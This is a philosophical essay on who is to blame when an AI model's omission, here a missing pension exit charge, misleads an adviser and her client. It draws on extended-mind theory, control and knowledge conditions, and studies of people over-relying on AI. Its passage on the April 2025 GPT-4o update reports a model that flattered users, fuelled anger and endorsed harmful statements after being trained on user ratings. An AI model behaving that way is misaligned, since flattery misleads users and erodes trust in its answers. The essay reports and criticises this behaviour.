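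Hanson also thinks his view better explains why responsibilities grow. A girl has some responsibility when she rides a bicycle, more when she drives a car, and far more if she becomes president and can order a nuclear attack. He argues that since she is the same person throughout, the responsible party must be a different combination each time. A simpler explanation is that she can do more harm with a car than with a bicycle, so she has to take more care.

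Hanson is more persuasive about systems in which we can't separate what the people and the computers contribute. Eurotransplant, which allocates donor organs among several countries, uses software that ranks patients by compatibility, age, waiting time and other factors. If such software also learned from experience, he argues, we would eventually be unable to tell what the people and the computers had each done, and could only hold the whole system responsible. He points out that we already do this with individuals. Genes, childhood and passing impulses all affect what someone does, but we blame the person without working out how much each contributed.

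The worked-through version of the pension case partly fits this description. After forty turns, it might be impossible to tell whether a particular line of thought came from the adviser or the model. The missing charge is easier to trace, because a transcript would show that the model's comparison left it out and that the adviser never raised it. Even where we can't separate the contributions, we might reasonably blame the people involved less, rather than blame a combination of people and software.

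Some philosophers object that nobody can punish a pair. Hanson answers that courts regularly do so when they suspend a reckless driver's licence, as do parents when they take away a toy that a child won't share. In his view, these penalties break up an "offending relationship" between a person and a thing. The adviser's firm could do the same by withdrawing her access to the model. He adds that punishment is a poor test of responsibility, because courts decide whether someone is guilty before they decide on a sentence, and psychologists punish rats with electric shocks without considering them guilty.

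Heersmink finds the point about relationships valuable but replies that only the human side of the relationship suffers, since a car doesn't care whether anyone drives it. He accepts that some pairs are agents, including Otto and his notebook, because Otto uses the notebook to carry out his intentions without having to think about how to use it. A scientific laboratory may not be an agent, because it may have no central person whose intentions the researchers and instruments carry out. But Heersmink holds that when an extended agent does wrong, only the person who controls it can be responsible. He therefore wouldn't blame the driver and program together for the errors in Apple's 2012 navigation program. He thinks it made sense that Apple removed the senior vice president in charge of the software.

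Heersmink makes a related criticism of the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who thinks that people and technologies share moral agency. Verbeek's main example is the ultrasound scan, which shows the fetus enlarged and apparently separate from the mother, and can reveal a heart condition. The parents therefore come to see the fetus as a possible patient about whom they must decide. Heersmink agrees that the scan deeply influences the decision, but says that the parents make it. He also doubts that the scan is part of their moral reasoning, because information passes only from the machine to them. The accepted version of the pension case is similar, except that the adviser did even less of the deciding than the parents do.

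Heersmink's reply doesn't fully answer Hanson's point about guilt and sentencing. If the pair is an agent and did the deed, the model's inability to suffer seems to be a problem for whoever sets the punishment. But blame is more than a step towards punishment. When the client blames someone, he expects them to recognise what they did wrong, and only the adviser could do that. Withdrawing her access to the model needn't express blame, just as a garage can take a car with bad brakes off the road without accusing anyone.

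It is also unclear what blaming the pair would achieve. *Extended Cognition, Personal Responsibility, And Relational Autonomy* asks whether extended entities could bear responsibility in addition to individuals or in place of them. If the pair is responsible in addition to the adviser, she is as blameworthy as before, but if it is responsible in her place, she escapes blame by using a model.

### An extended mind without an extended agent

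Heersmink accepts that there are extended agents but blames only the human in them. One can also accept that minds extend but deny that agents do. On this view, an agent must experience itself as the source of its actions and understand what its beliefs and intentions are about. Otherwise it couldn't examine its reasons or regard its decisions as its own. Both abilities depend on consciousness, so if consciousness doesn't extend beyond the head, neither does the agent.

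David Chalmers himself argues that consciousness doesn't extend. He associates it with information that is directly available for controlling what a person does overall. The address in Otto's notebook has to get from the page to his eye, then to the visual cortex, and then to the parts of the brain that exercise this control. The brain processes that go with consciousness are already somewhere in the last of these stages. A belief doesn't have to be conscious, so Otto's belief about the museum can be in the notebook, but Otto alone has the belief and decides to go to the museum.

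Another argument is that if a person's self is a higher-level property of a physical system, it doesn't have a location the way a notebook does, so it makes little sense to ask whether it extends outside the skull. The physical system behind Otto's memory can include his notebook without the notebook being part of Otto.

Suppose Otto commits a crime and can remember it only because he wrote it down. If the notebook is part of who he is, a court should punish Otto together with his notebook, and Otto without it could plead that he is a different person. Most of us would want to punish Otto. This gives us a reason to prefer a theory that avoids these consequences, though it doesn't prove that agents can't extend, since a theory can have strange consequences and still be true.

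Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza defend the idea of extended agents out of concern for people who depend heavily on a device. They argue that if someone loses a device she has always used for a task, it would be unjust to hold her fully responsible for failing at that task, because she is no longer the same moral agent. It would be unjust, but we can explain why without treating the device as part of her. A carpenter whose tools are stolen isn't to blame for an unfinished table, and nobody thinks the tools were part of him.

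The case against extended agents relies heavily on experience. The babysitter who forgot the allergy had no experience of forgetting it, so her feeling of being the source of her actions can't explain why we blame her for the lapse. A person may have to be conscious for others to blame her, but her being conscious doesn't determine which errors they can blame her for. The argument gives us a reason to blame the adviser instead of the pair, if we blame either. It would also leave her as the only candidate for blame within a thinking process that other people built and that runs partly outside her, so it matters more whether she has an excuse.

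### Blaming the model

Keshet argues that a language model can't take the share of the blame that would have gone to a careless colleague. Moral responsibility, he says, requires an agent that makes commitments. To make one, the agent must have thoughts that mean something to it and be able to regard its actions as its own. Keshet counts this combination as the kind of free will that responsibility needs, and argues that language models have neither part.

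Keshet explains the requirement about meaning with two examples. When someone thinks there is a dog in a yard, her thought means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that displays 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way. If the number is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake. Keshet puts language models in the same category as the thermometer, so on his account leaving out the exit charge was also a malfunction.

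The title of his paper refers to how models produce text. At each step, the model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The system can always take the most probable token or draw at random from the likelier ones, so the same question may get different answers. Keshet argues that a random draw isn't a choice. If the adviser had asked her question again, the answer might have included the exit charge, but not because the model had reconsidered. He extends the argument to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and sometimes generate several candidate answers. He says that selecting the most frequent candidate is different from understanding the candidates as competing reasons and endorsing one.

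Randomness matters less than the title suggests, because Keshet would also deny responsibility to a model that always chose the most probable token. His argument depends on the claim that nothing means anything to a model, and a description of the model's mechanism can't establish that. A description of a human brain purely in terms of neurons firing wouldn't mention commitments either. Keshet allows that human meaning may be physical, so he needs some other difference between brains and models, and he finds it mainly in training. He says models learn to predict the next token in human text, with little or no contact with the things the text is about. Companies now also train models by having them generate answers and rewarding the better ones. But this doesn't show that anything matters to a model, any more than Hanson's electric shocks make a rat guilty.

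It is easier to show that a model has no stake in what happens afterwards. In an online discussion called *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, the original poster points out that, until recently, anything that could give reasons for its actions could also be held responsible for them. Language models may be an exception. One commenter says that they can't make amends or suffer penalties, that nobody can compel them to do anything or rely on their testimony, and that they don't continue to exist as one coherent thing. The commenter gives little argument for these points, and some may depend on how companies run models today. But they fit the pension case well, because the model could write the client an apology but would lose nothing by doing so and couldn't repay any of the £12,000.

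The case for treating AI systems as moral agents goes back to a 2004 paper by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders. *Artificial intelligences as extended minds. Why not?* (Pellegrino and Garasic, 2020) describes Floridi's artificial agent as a system that interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without a direct external cause, and can learn new ways of operating from experience. Floridi thinks such a system can be accountable for good and harm without being responsible for it, because it can't form intentions. He calls this "mindless morality" and compares these systems to children and animals, whose actions we can judge as good or bad while holding their parents and owners fully responsible.

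Accountability in Floridi's sense is much weaker than answerability, since a system can be accountable without owing anyone an explanation. If the adviser's model meets Floridi's conditions, we could say that it harmed the client and that someone should correct or withdraw it. But we would have no reason to blame the adviser or the developer any less. If anything, the comparison with parents and owners suggests that the adviser and developer are responsible.

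Pellegrino and Garasic think Floridi gave up on artificial minds too quickly. They take the extended-mind thesis to mean that human knowledge often comes from a whole system, not from a brain alone. They argue that if the system is what matters, one made entirely of artificial parts could also have knowledge and a mind, and so might be morally responsible. They claim only that this is conceptually possible, and only if the extended-mind thesis is defensible and certain ideas about collective intentions are correct.

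Even the limited claim goes well beyond the examples that inspired it. Each of Clark and Chalmers's examples includes a person whose thinking extends into something else. Without Otto, his notebook wouldn't be part of a mind. A functionalist, who identifies mental states by the job they do, could well accept artificial minds, but she wouldn't need the idea of extension to do so. Keshet replies that similar behaviour doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it, though he doesn't say what evidence would. Having a mind wouldn't settle whether a system is responsible anyway, since young children have minds and we don't hold them fully responsible. The functional argument gives us a reason not to rule out blameworthy AI systems forever, but no reason to blame this model for the exit charge.

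### Part or party

Some of these ideas are incompatible, and the notation of Hernández-Orallo and Vold helps to show why. If the adviser and the model are A[E], one extended thinker, then the model is part of her, and she can no more share the blame with it than the babysitter can share it with her own memory. Telakivi and colleagues likewise deny that an extended agent's action is a collaboration. If the adviser and the model are instead A+E, two collaborators, we can ask whether the model deserves some of the blame. But its omission is then no longer an error in her own reasoning, so Premise 2 of the argument fails, and the remaining question is whether she was wrong to trust the model.

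People in a dispute may want to describe the model both as part of the adviser's thinking and as a separate party. The adviser might tell her client that she was so thorough because she and the model reasoned as one mind, then blame the model for the mistake. A developer would be equally inconsistent if it advertised its model as a colleague and then, after the complaint, said the model was simply part of the adviser's thinking.

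The relation between them could change during a conversation. The model might be part of her thinking while it does sums she has set up, and a separate party when it raises considerations she hadn't thought of. That would be consistent, but we would still have to decide which it was when it left out the exit charge. Treating integration as a matter of degree doesn't avoid the choice. Even if the model were half integrated into her thinking, it wouldn't follow that it deserved half the blame, because the degree of integration doesn't determine whether a model can deserve any.

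The choice is less strict when E is a person. Clark and Chalmers allow that some of a man's beliefs might reside in his secretary. If she loses an important letter, we can blame her, even if she is part of how he thinks. So something can be part of one person's thinking and still be a separate party, if it can bear blame. The model probably can't, for the reasons Keshet and the online commenter give, and calling it a collaborator doesn't change that. The example also raises another doubt about premise 1. We wouldn't normally treat the lost letter as her employer's own lapse, however much he relied on her, perhaps because the lapse is already hers.

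When E is a model, the adviser is the only person inside A[E] who can take the blame, but people outside it can be blamed too. A patient with a defective implant can blame the manufacturer without first proving that the implant was never part of her. Likewise, the developer and the adviser's firm are separate parties who can be blamed whether she and the model are A[E] or A+E.

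## What the user controls and what the user can know

Using a model can help or hinder the adviser in meeting both the control condition and the knowledge condition. The model might give her access to facts she would otherwise have missed, or it might in effect make a decision that she believes she is making herself.

### Guidance control

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza say they think responsibility requires only what they call guidance control. Suppose a learner driver turns right in a car with dual controls. If she had tried to turn left, her instructor would have taken over and turned right anyway. She couldn't have made the car go any other way, but she had guidance control because she steered it herself and the instructor never touched his controls. Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements, responsiveness to reasons and ownership, apply to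 the process that actually produced the action.

A process responds to reasons if it lets a person recognise a sensible range of them, including some moral ones, and would lead her to act differently in at least one situation where she had good reason to. It needn't respond to every reason. If it had to, nobody could be responsible for doing wrong, since a wrongdoer always fails to act on a reason to act better.

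The worked-through version of the pension case passes this test easily. If the client had said that he needed the money within six months, the adviser and the model would have taken that into account. They missed one important reason, as forgetful people do. The accepted version is harder, because the answer depends on what counts as the process. If the process was "ask the model and paste whatever comes back", it fails the test, because she would have pasted an absurd recommendation as readily as a sensible one. But the process may also have included her habit of deciding which answers to read, and she might have read this one if the client had been her mother. Fischer and Ravizza give no general rule for picking out the relevant process and rely on judgment about cases.

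In their technical sense of ownership, a person makes a process her own by taking responsibility for it. She must see herself as the source of what she does, accept that others can fairly resent or praise her for it, and base these views on suitable evidence. Most people come to do this as they grow up, and they do it for whole kinds of process, such as ordinary deliberation, not for each action separately. If a neuroscientist secretly implanted a device that produced someone's decisions, the process would run entirely inside her head, but it would not be her own.

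A process can be inside a person's head without being their own, and there seems to be no reason why a process that runs partly through a model couldn't be their own. An adviser didn't make the model she reasons with and can't inspect it, but the same is true of her brain. She has taken responsibility for reasoning with the model if she knows that she does so, regards the recommendations as hers and accepts that clients may blame her for them.

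The evidence requirement causes more problems. If the developer replaced the model last week, the adviser's year of experience is evidence about a process that has since changed. A small update probably leaves her with the same kind of process, much as a bad night's sleep would. But a new version that secretly favoured one pension provider would be more like the neuroscientist's implant.

Users who disown the process are also a hard case. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes people who sent partners or relatives messages that a model had drafted, then told the model things like "it wasn't me". This doesn't excuse them, because they knew what they were doing when they sent the messages. But an adviser might always have thought of her recommendations as the model's work rather than her own. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, she may not own the process, so her careless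 attitude would protect her from blame. We could reply that she ought to have taken responsibility for it, but then ownership would depend on what she should have accepted rather than what she did accept.

### Devices that change who is responsible

Guidance control concerns particular actions. Telakivi and colleagues ask whether an extender can change a person's standing as a moral agent, at least in some area of life. They adapt three conditions for moral agency from earlier work by Kenneth Himma. A moral agent must be able to choose freely, able to deliberate about what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and motivated and able to act on that deliberation. These abilities can be stronger or weaker, and someone may have them in some situations but not others.

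They imagine three people who become responsible with the help of a device. Mari has borderline personality disorder so severe that she can't choose freely when her emotions are intense, and a smart shirt helps her control her impulses. Riku can't tell when he has upset someone, so he can't consider what to do about it. A helmet that detects emotions in faces and voices alerts him. Lisa is depressed. She knows what she ought to do but can't bring herself to start, and a pump gives her a chemical boost at the right moment.

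Another three start out as responsible agents and become less so. Reko lets an app plan his days until his choices come from the app. Jari buys a memory enhancer that sometimes gives him vivid images of events that never happened, and he starts basing moral decisions on them. Sari hands difficult moral decisions to a "moral enhancer" and keeps doing the right thing for a while, but the reasons stop feeling like hers and she loses the motivation to act on them.

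These devices are hypothetical, though Telakivi and colleagues think the technology for many of them already exists. Jari is most like the adviser, since both rely on a faulty account of the facts. But it isn't obvious that Jari has stopped being a moral agent. Someone who acts on forged letters can still reason about right and wrong, and has an excuse if the forgery was good. Telakivi and colleagues themselves distinguish excuses, such as a mistake, from exemptions, such as a serious mental disorder, which take a person outside the practice of blame. One bad comparison could at most give the adviser an excuse. If she pasted in every recommendation for years, she might become more like Reko, at least at work.

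Telakivi and colleagues notice an asymmetry in these examples. All six people are coupled to an extender, but we readily say that the person and the device together make up the moral agent when the device helps, and that the person alone is the agent and the device is interfering with her when it harms. They suggest a possible reason for the difference, which is that if certain abilities make someone a moral agent, whatever supplies those abilities belongs to the agent and whatever suppresses them doesn't.

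This rule works for devices that only help or only harm. The adviser's model did both in one answer, getting the arithmetic right but leaving out the charge. Under the rule, it might be part of her for the arithmetic and outside her for the omission. We would then be drawing the boundary according to whether the model had served her well, so we couldn't use the boundary as independent evidence about blame. Telakivi and colleagues also report the view of Clowes, Smart and Heersmink that the largest open questions about responsibility stay the same however we classify the device.

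The helpful devices do show how a model can make it easier to blame someone. With his helmet, Riku has much less excuse for ignoring a friend he has upset than he would without it. Likewise, if the adviser's model could search every provider's fee schedule in seconds, she would have less excuse for not knowing a fee, because she could have asked it which charges it had left out.

### A duty to examine one's reasons

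Philosophers usually apply the knowledge condition after something has gone wrong, which the philosopher Babushkina thinks is too late. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, she argues that AI ethics has focused on whom to blame for harm and neglected what people should do while they are still deciding. Someone can be ready to take the blame for a bad decision and still do nothing to avoid making one.

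In her main example, you are deciding whether to adopt an animal you can't see, and you will take it home only if it is a dog. An AI system called the Best Classification System Ever examines a photograph and gives you a percentage for "dog". Its advertised success rate is high, but all the wolf pictures used to build it had snow in the background, so it identifies wolves by the snow. It might classify a wolf photographed on grass as a dog, and you don't know that.

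Suppose you bring home a wolf because an AI system, your only source, identified it as a dog. If your family asks why, you need to explain why the system's output was a good reason to believe it was a dog, not just say that you believed it. Babushkina concludes that anyone who uses an AI output in a decision has an obligation to evaluate whether it is a good reason. The obligation is moral, because other people may get hurt, and also a requirement of rationality. It includes taking reasonable precautions against being deceived. If the output isn't a good enough reason, you don't know enough to decide, and you should wait, look for other confirmation, or accept that you are taking a moral risk.

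The client could press the adviser in the same way. "The model recommended it" explains her belief about the transfer without justifying it.

However, you could think carefully about the percentage and never discover the snow. You might ask about the success rate, learn that it was high, and reasonably stop there. So the obligation can't require users to find out how a system really works. It could more plausibly require them to compare the output with something independent, such as the animal itself. Babushkina says that people should never use AI in decisions without some further way of validating the truth. "Never" seems too strong, because a system would save little work if its users had to confirm every output independently.

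She also argues that beliefs based on such outputs don't amount to knowledge, because when they are true, it is largely by luck. That argument fits the snow classifier, but it applies less well to a system that has performed reliably on every kind of photograph, including the kind in front of you. How much checking is reasonable surely depends on how often the system is wrong, how much is at stake and how hard it is to check. Asking the old pension provider about its charges would have taken the adviser one phone call, which is very little effort when someone's retirement savings are at stake.

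In the worked-through version, the adviser evaluated the model's output using the model's own figures, which is a bit like running the same photograph through the classifier twice. She put in the effort Babushkina asks for but got no independent evidence.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

When the adviser in the accepted version pasted in the answer, she didn't know about the charge, and she couldn't have learned of it from the screen. We might still blame her by tracing, which bases blame for a later error on an earlier choice that led to it. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he chose to drink knowing he would drive. The adviser chose to rely on the model, and she may also have chosen not to test it on old cases where she already knew the charges.

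Tracing works only if the person could have foreseen roughly this kind of harm when she made the earlier choice. Manuel Vargas argued in 2005 that people often could not have foreseen it. One of his examples is Jeff, who deliberately becomes a jerk as a teenager because he thinks it will make him popular. Years later, as a manager, he is cruel to employees while laying them off. He seems blameworthy for the cruelty, but it is hard to believe he could have foreseen it at fifteen.

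Whether the adviser could have foreseen the client's loss depends on how we describe it. When she started using the model, she could have foreseen that it would sometimes leave out something expensive, but not that it would leave out this client's exit charge. The broad description seems to be enough, since a drunk driver is responsible even if he couldn't foresee which pedestrian he would hit. But anyone who buys a tool or hires a colleague can foresee occasional mistakes, so relying on the model can't be a fault for that reason alone. Any fault must lie in how she relied on it, such as having no separate way to catch missing fees.

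Lost skill makes this harder. Telakivi and colleagues describe a taxi driver who always uses a navigation app. She gets around the city very well with it but could barely navigate without it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, cite a 2025 observational study of doctors performing colonoscopies as evidence that repeatedly deferring to AI can erode unaided diagnostic performance. An adviser could lose the habit of looking for exit charges in the same way. No single consultation would cause the loss, and each might have been sensible at the time. Eventually, she might lack the knowledge she needed to notice that anything was missing.

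Babushkina thinks that people can be blameworthy for letting their own judgment erode, unless someone intentionally deceived or forced them. She says that habits influence us but that we can in principle revise them. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) suggests how hard this can be. It describes software engineering students who stopped evaluating what AI produced and turned to it even more when they got stuck. They felt ashamed of relying on it and frustrated when it was confidently wrong. The paper interprets these feelings as leaving them with less reason to break the habit. These are the students' own accounts, so we can't tell from them how common the pattern is. But if the habit feeds itself, the best time to blame someone for it is early, when she could still have changed it easily, though she also had the least evidence then that she needed to.

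Other people may also have made the earlier choice for her. Telakivi and colleagues say that our judgment should depend partly on whether the user chose to adopt the device and knew the risks. They add that such devices may become as hard to avoid as smartphones, and that people may struggle to stop using them because the devices are addictive or because they have lost the old ability. Suppose the firm that bought the model also gave the adviser so many clients that she could serve them all only by accepting the model's answers quickly. Tracing would then lead to the firm's decision as well as hers. She could still have phoned the old provider about this one client, so the pressure would reduce her blame without removing it.

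### Do people check?

All this assumes that users could reasonably be expected to check. Researchers have recently run several experiments that bear on whether they do.

Shaw and Nave gave people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. In the first experiment, some of the 359 participants had to work alone and others could consult a chatbot whenever they wanted. Shaw and Nave secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short explanation each time.

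People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They opened it on just over half the puzzles, and when they opened it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. They were more confident than people working alone, at 77 on a 100-point scale compared with 65, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

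Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender". The 79.8% figure probably overstates it. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and participants working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. Some participants who "followed" the chatbot would therefore have made the same mistake without it, and others may have thought about its explanation and found it convincing. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that the chatbot caused mistakes.

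A later experiment in the same series, with 450 participants, tested whether people could do better. Half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the other group. So part of the failure was within their control. But they still accepted most of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them, and because they received both money and feedback, we can't tell which one helped.

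In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) looked at whether people learn from experience. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. Depending on the group, the model argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, in half of them, or in none. The students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the student.

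The AI advisor persuaded the student on the fifth question over 95% of the time if it had always been right before, and 61% of the time if it had always been wrong. The student had been unsure about that question, which partly explains why even an advisor with such a bad record was so often persuasive. The instructions had warned students that the advisor might not always be correct and told them to think critically.

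Jones and colleagues report that people trusted consistently helpful models more than consistently unhelpful ones only when they got feedback on the correct answers. Across their experiments, the helpful models persuaded people 67% of the time with feedback, and the unhelpful ones 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The adviser would therefore learn what her model tends to miss over a year of use only if she found out when it had missed something. Jones and colleagues mention financial advice as an area where feedback may come late. A client might not notice an exit charge for months, and might never connect it with the comparison.

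Jones and colleagues also found that conversations with a model were much more persuasive than a bare statement of its answer. Arguing with her model for forty turns may have made the adviser more certain, so we shouldn't assume she was better placed to notice the omission than the one who pasted.

People can also avoid error by admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because their language model nearly always got these wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and those who could consult it declined 6% of the time.

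A later experiment also asked about confidence. When no money was at stake, people who could consult the AI got 10% of the questions right, and their average confidence was 76 out of 100. Those without AI got 28% right, with an average confidence of 30. Paying people for correct answers and fining them for wrong ones helped a little. In another experiment, which reminded participants of the payments before each question, the share of "I don't know" answers among people with AI rose from 2% to 8%, compared with 41% among people without AI under the same payments.

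These were trivial questions with tiny sums at stake, and Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose ones the model would get wrong. Professionals may behave differently when a client's savings are involved. But the finding suggests that a model can weaken the knowledge condition not only by giving a person a false belief, but also by making an answer available that removes the uncertainty that would have given her a reason to check.

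Most studies infer from people's final answers whether they checked what the AI told them. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review this research in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and distinguish being sceptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it. Someone may doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. They found that nearly every study measured reliance, while few measured scepticism or checking directly. So the experiments are better evidence that people end up with wrong answers than that they never tried to check.

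The same review found that general warnings have weak and mixed effects. In one study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and citing sources also helped people avoid wrong answers. Citations would have helped the adviser less, because there is no citation to follow for a charge that was left out.

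People can also try to make themselves think first, for example by writing down their own answer before they see the model's. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), such measures often reduce over-reliance more reliably than explanations do, but three of them failed in a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Developers decide whether to build such steps into their products.

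Sharma and colleagues used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgments, or lead them to hand over decisions that depended on their values. Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software development.

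Users whose conversations were flagged for handing over decisions or actions to the model very often accepted what it gave them and seldom pushed back. These users are a selected group, because a user who argued with the model was less likely to be flagged. Transcripts also don't record what people do afterwards, such as phoning a pension provider. The low overall rates don't contradict the laboratory results, because Sharma and colleagues did not count ordinary factual errors that users failed to notice. The adviser's conversation might not have been flagged.

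### What users should have known

The simplest use of this evidence is as an excuse. If most people accept a model's wrong answers, the adviser can say that she did what anyone would have done. This is a good reply if "should have known" means that a typical person would have noticed.

But people are often still at fault for a failing that is common. If most drivers on a road exceed the speed limit, each of them can still be at fault for an accident. People who rely on a professional expect her to do what the job requires, even if her colleagues don't. Blanchard and colleagues note that when lawyers filed documents containing citations invented by AI, judges similarly treated these as failures of professional verification, not as excusable errors by a tool.

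It seems unfair to blame someone for failing to do what she couldn't do, so the evidence has more force if it shows that people can't check well. The experiments only partly show this. Money and feedback more than doubled how often Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong answers, so many of them could have done better. Yet even with money at stake and feedback after every question, they still went along with most of the wrong answers. It seems too much to expect anyone to stay alert through hundreds of fluent answers, most of them correct. People who did better on a short intelligence test were also less likely to be misled, and nobody is at fault for their score.

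We can accept this and still expect the adviser to have known about the charge, because she didn't have to rely on staying alert. She could have kept a list of the fees that pension transfers can trigger and gone through it with the old provider every time, whatever the model wrote. As we learn more about how easily people accept a model's answers without checking, a lapse on the day becomes more excusable, but a professional has less excuse for lacking a routine that would catch it.

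On this view, the two advisers who used a chat window are more alike than they first seemed. Both could have learned of the charge by asking the old provider, but neither did. If a competent adviser would have asked, both should have known. They may still deserve different amounts of blame, because the one who worked through the comparison was trying to protect her client and the one who pasted in the answer was not trying very hard. If the charge was so unusual that no competent adviser would have asked, both have a good excuse for the loss, although the client could still fairly blame the one who pasted in the answer for sending him advice she hadn't read. The adviser who delegated the transfer to an AI agent needed to have her routine in place before she went to sleep.

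It is harder to say that clients using a model on their own should have known. A man who asks a chatbot about his pension may never have heard of exit charges. He can't check for fees he doesn't know exist, and a general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes won't help him identify them. He could ask a professional, but he may have used the chatbot to avoid that expense. If he loses £12,000, we might think he was unwise to rely on the chatbot for such a large decision, but it would be unreasonable to say he should have noticed that it had left out the charge.

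## What the developer answers for

Users may have little chance of noticing a fee that a model has left out, but the developer could run the model on a thousand past transfers with known charges and count how many it leaves out. An adviser couldn't do that during ordinary work, so the developer can know more about the model's typical errors than the people who reason with it.

### What the developer decides

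The developer also controls much of what reaches the user. Here is how some of its decisions might affect the adviser in the pension case.

| What the developer decides | How it could enter the adviser's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Training | Whether the model tends to include fees in its comparisons |
| Defaults | How thorough and how agreeable its answers are when she doesn't ask for anything special |
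| Memory | Which earlier cases and corrections it brings up again |
| Personalisation | Whether it leans towards transfers like those she has favoured before |
| Updates | Whether what she learned about it last year is still true |
| Confidence cues | Whether a guess looks like a fact, so that she sees no need to phone the old provider |
| Warnings | Whether she learns that it often misses fees, or only that it can make mistakes |
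| Withdrawal | Whether she can still make the comparison next week |

Her firm shares some of these decisions. Its standing instructions, for example, could have told the model to list every charge.

Training is the hardest to see from outside. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company scores a model's answers during training using several "reward signals", including whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. The weight the company gives each signal affects how the model behaves. If a developer's signals favoured short, tidy comparisons, its model might learn to leave out fees that looked minor, and the adviser would see only the tidy comparison.

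A model's memory features can mislead a careful user. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) points out that these features keep a profile of the user but don't preserve the working conversation. When a conversation gets too long for the model, the service may close it or replace the earlier part with a summary. An adviser might mention in turn five that her client needs his money within six months, and a summary might drop this by turn thirty. She would reasonably assume that the model was still taking it into account.

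Developers also decide how much a model resembles a colleague. Klenk (2025) argues in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that these systems invite people to treat their output as if it came from someone with intentions, and that conversational design strengthens the effect. Even users who know otherwise may become less vigilant. Developers could design a system to disclose the assumptions behind its answers. A note that the comparison excluded exit charges would have helped the adviser who worked through the comparison, but not the one who pasted it in unread.

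### A flattering update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. ChatGPT, which a great many people use to help them reason, had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says it endorsed harmful and delusional statements. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

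OpenAI's early assessment was that the flattery came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. In some cases, the memory feature made the flattery worse.

OpenAI had more warning than its users did. Its staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for a while but had no pre-release test for it. The tests they did run looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later described that as the wrong call. It didn't announce the change in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, so users had little reason to be on their guard.

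If an adviser asked ChatGPT that weekend whether her recommendation was sound, then on the extended view her own second thoughts had become less critical, and on the embedded view a source she consulted had started flattering her. On either view, OpenAI made the change and she didn't know about it. Users' ratings went into the training, but someone who gives a pleasant answer a thumbs-up isn't agreeing to make everyone's answers more pleasant, and OpenAI accepted that it was responsible for interpreting the ratings. OpenAI gave no figure for how many people acted on bad advice, so the episode is better evidence of who had control than of how much harm resulted.

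### Dilution and interference

Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that close integration may dilute the developer's responsibility. If an extender leaves its user in control, she may seem simply an enhanced human, who would plausibly remain responsible for what she does. They suspect manufacturers could put responsibility for extenders on the user, as they usually do in software licences. Companies would then have a reason to prefer extended humans. Where the law bans an autonomous system from a job, or requires a human to supervise it, a company could employ a person and have the same system extend her.

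The accepted version of the pension case shows how this could happen. Suppose the rules require a qualified adviser to approve every transfer. The firm employs one, and she pastes in whatever the model recommends. The firm has obeyed the rule, but the adviser has signed off on a decision that the model in effect made.

This is a good reason to worry about dilution, but it doesn't give the developer a defence. The adviser controlled whether to accept the answer, but not the model's tendency to leave out charges. Her control over that decision doesn't make the developer any less responsible for the tendency.

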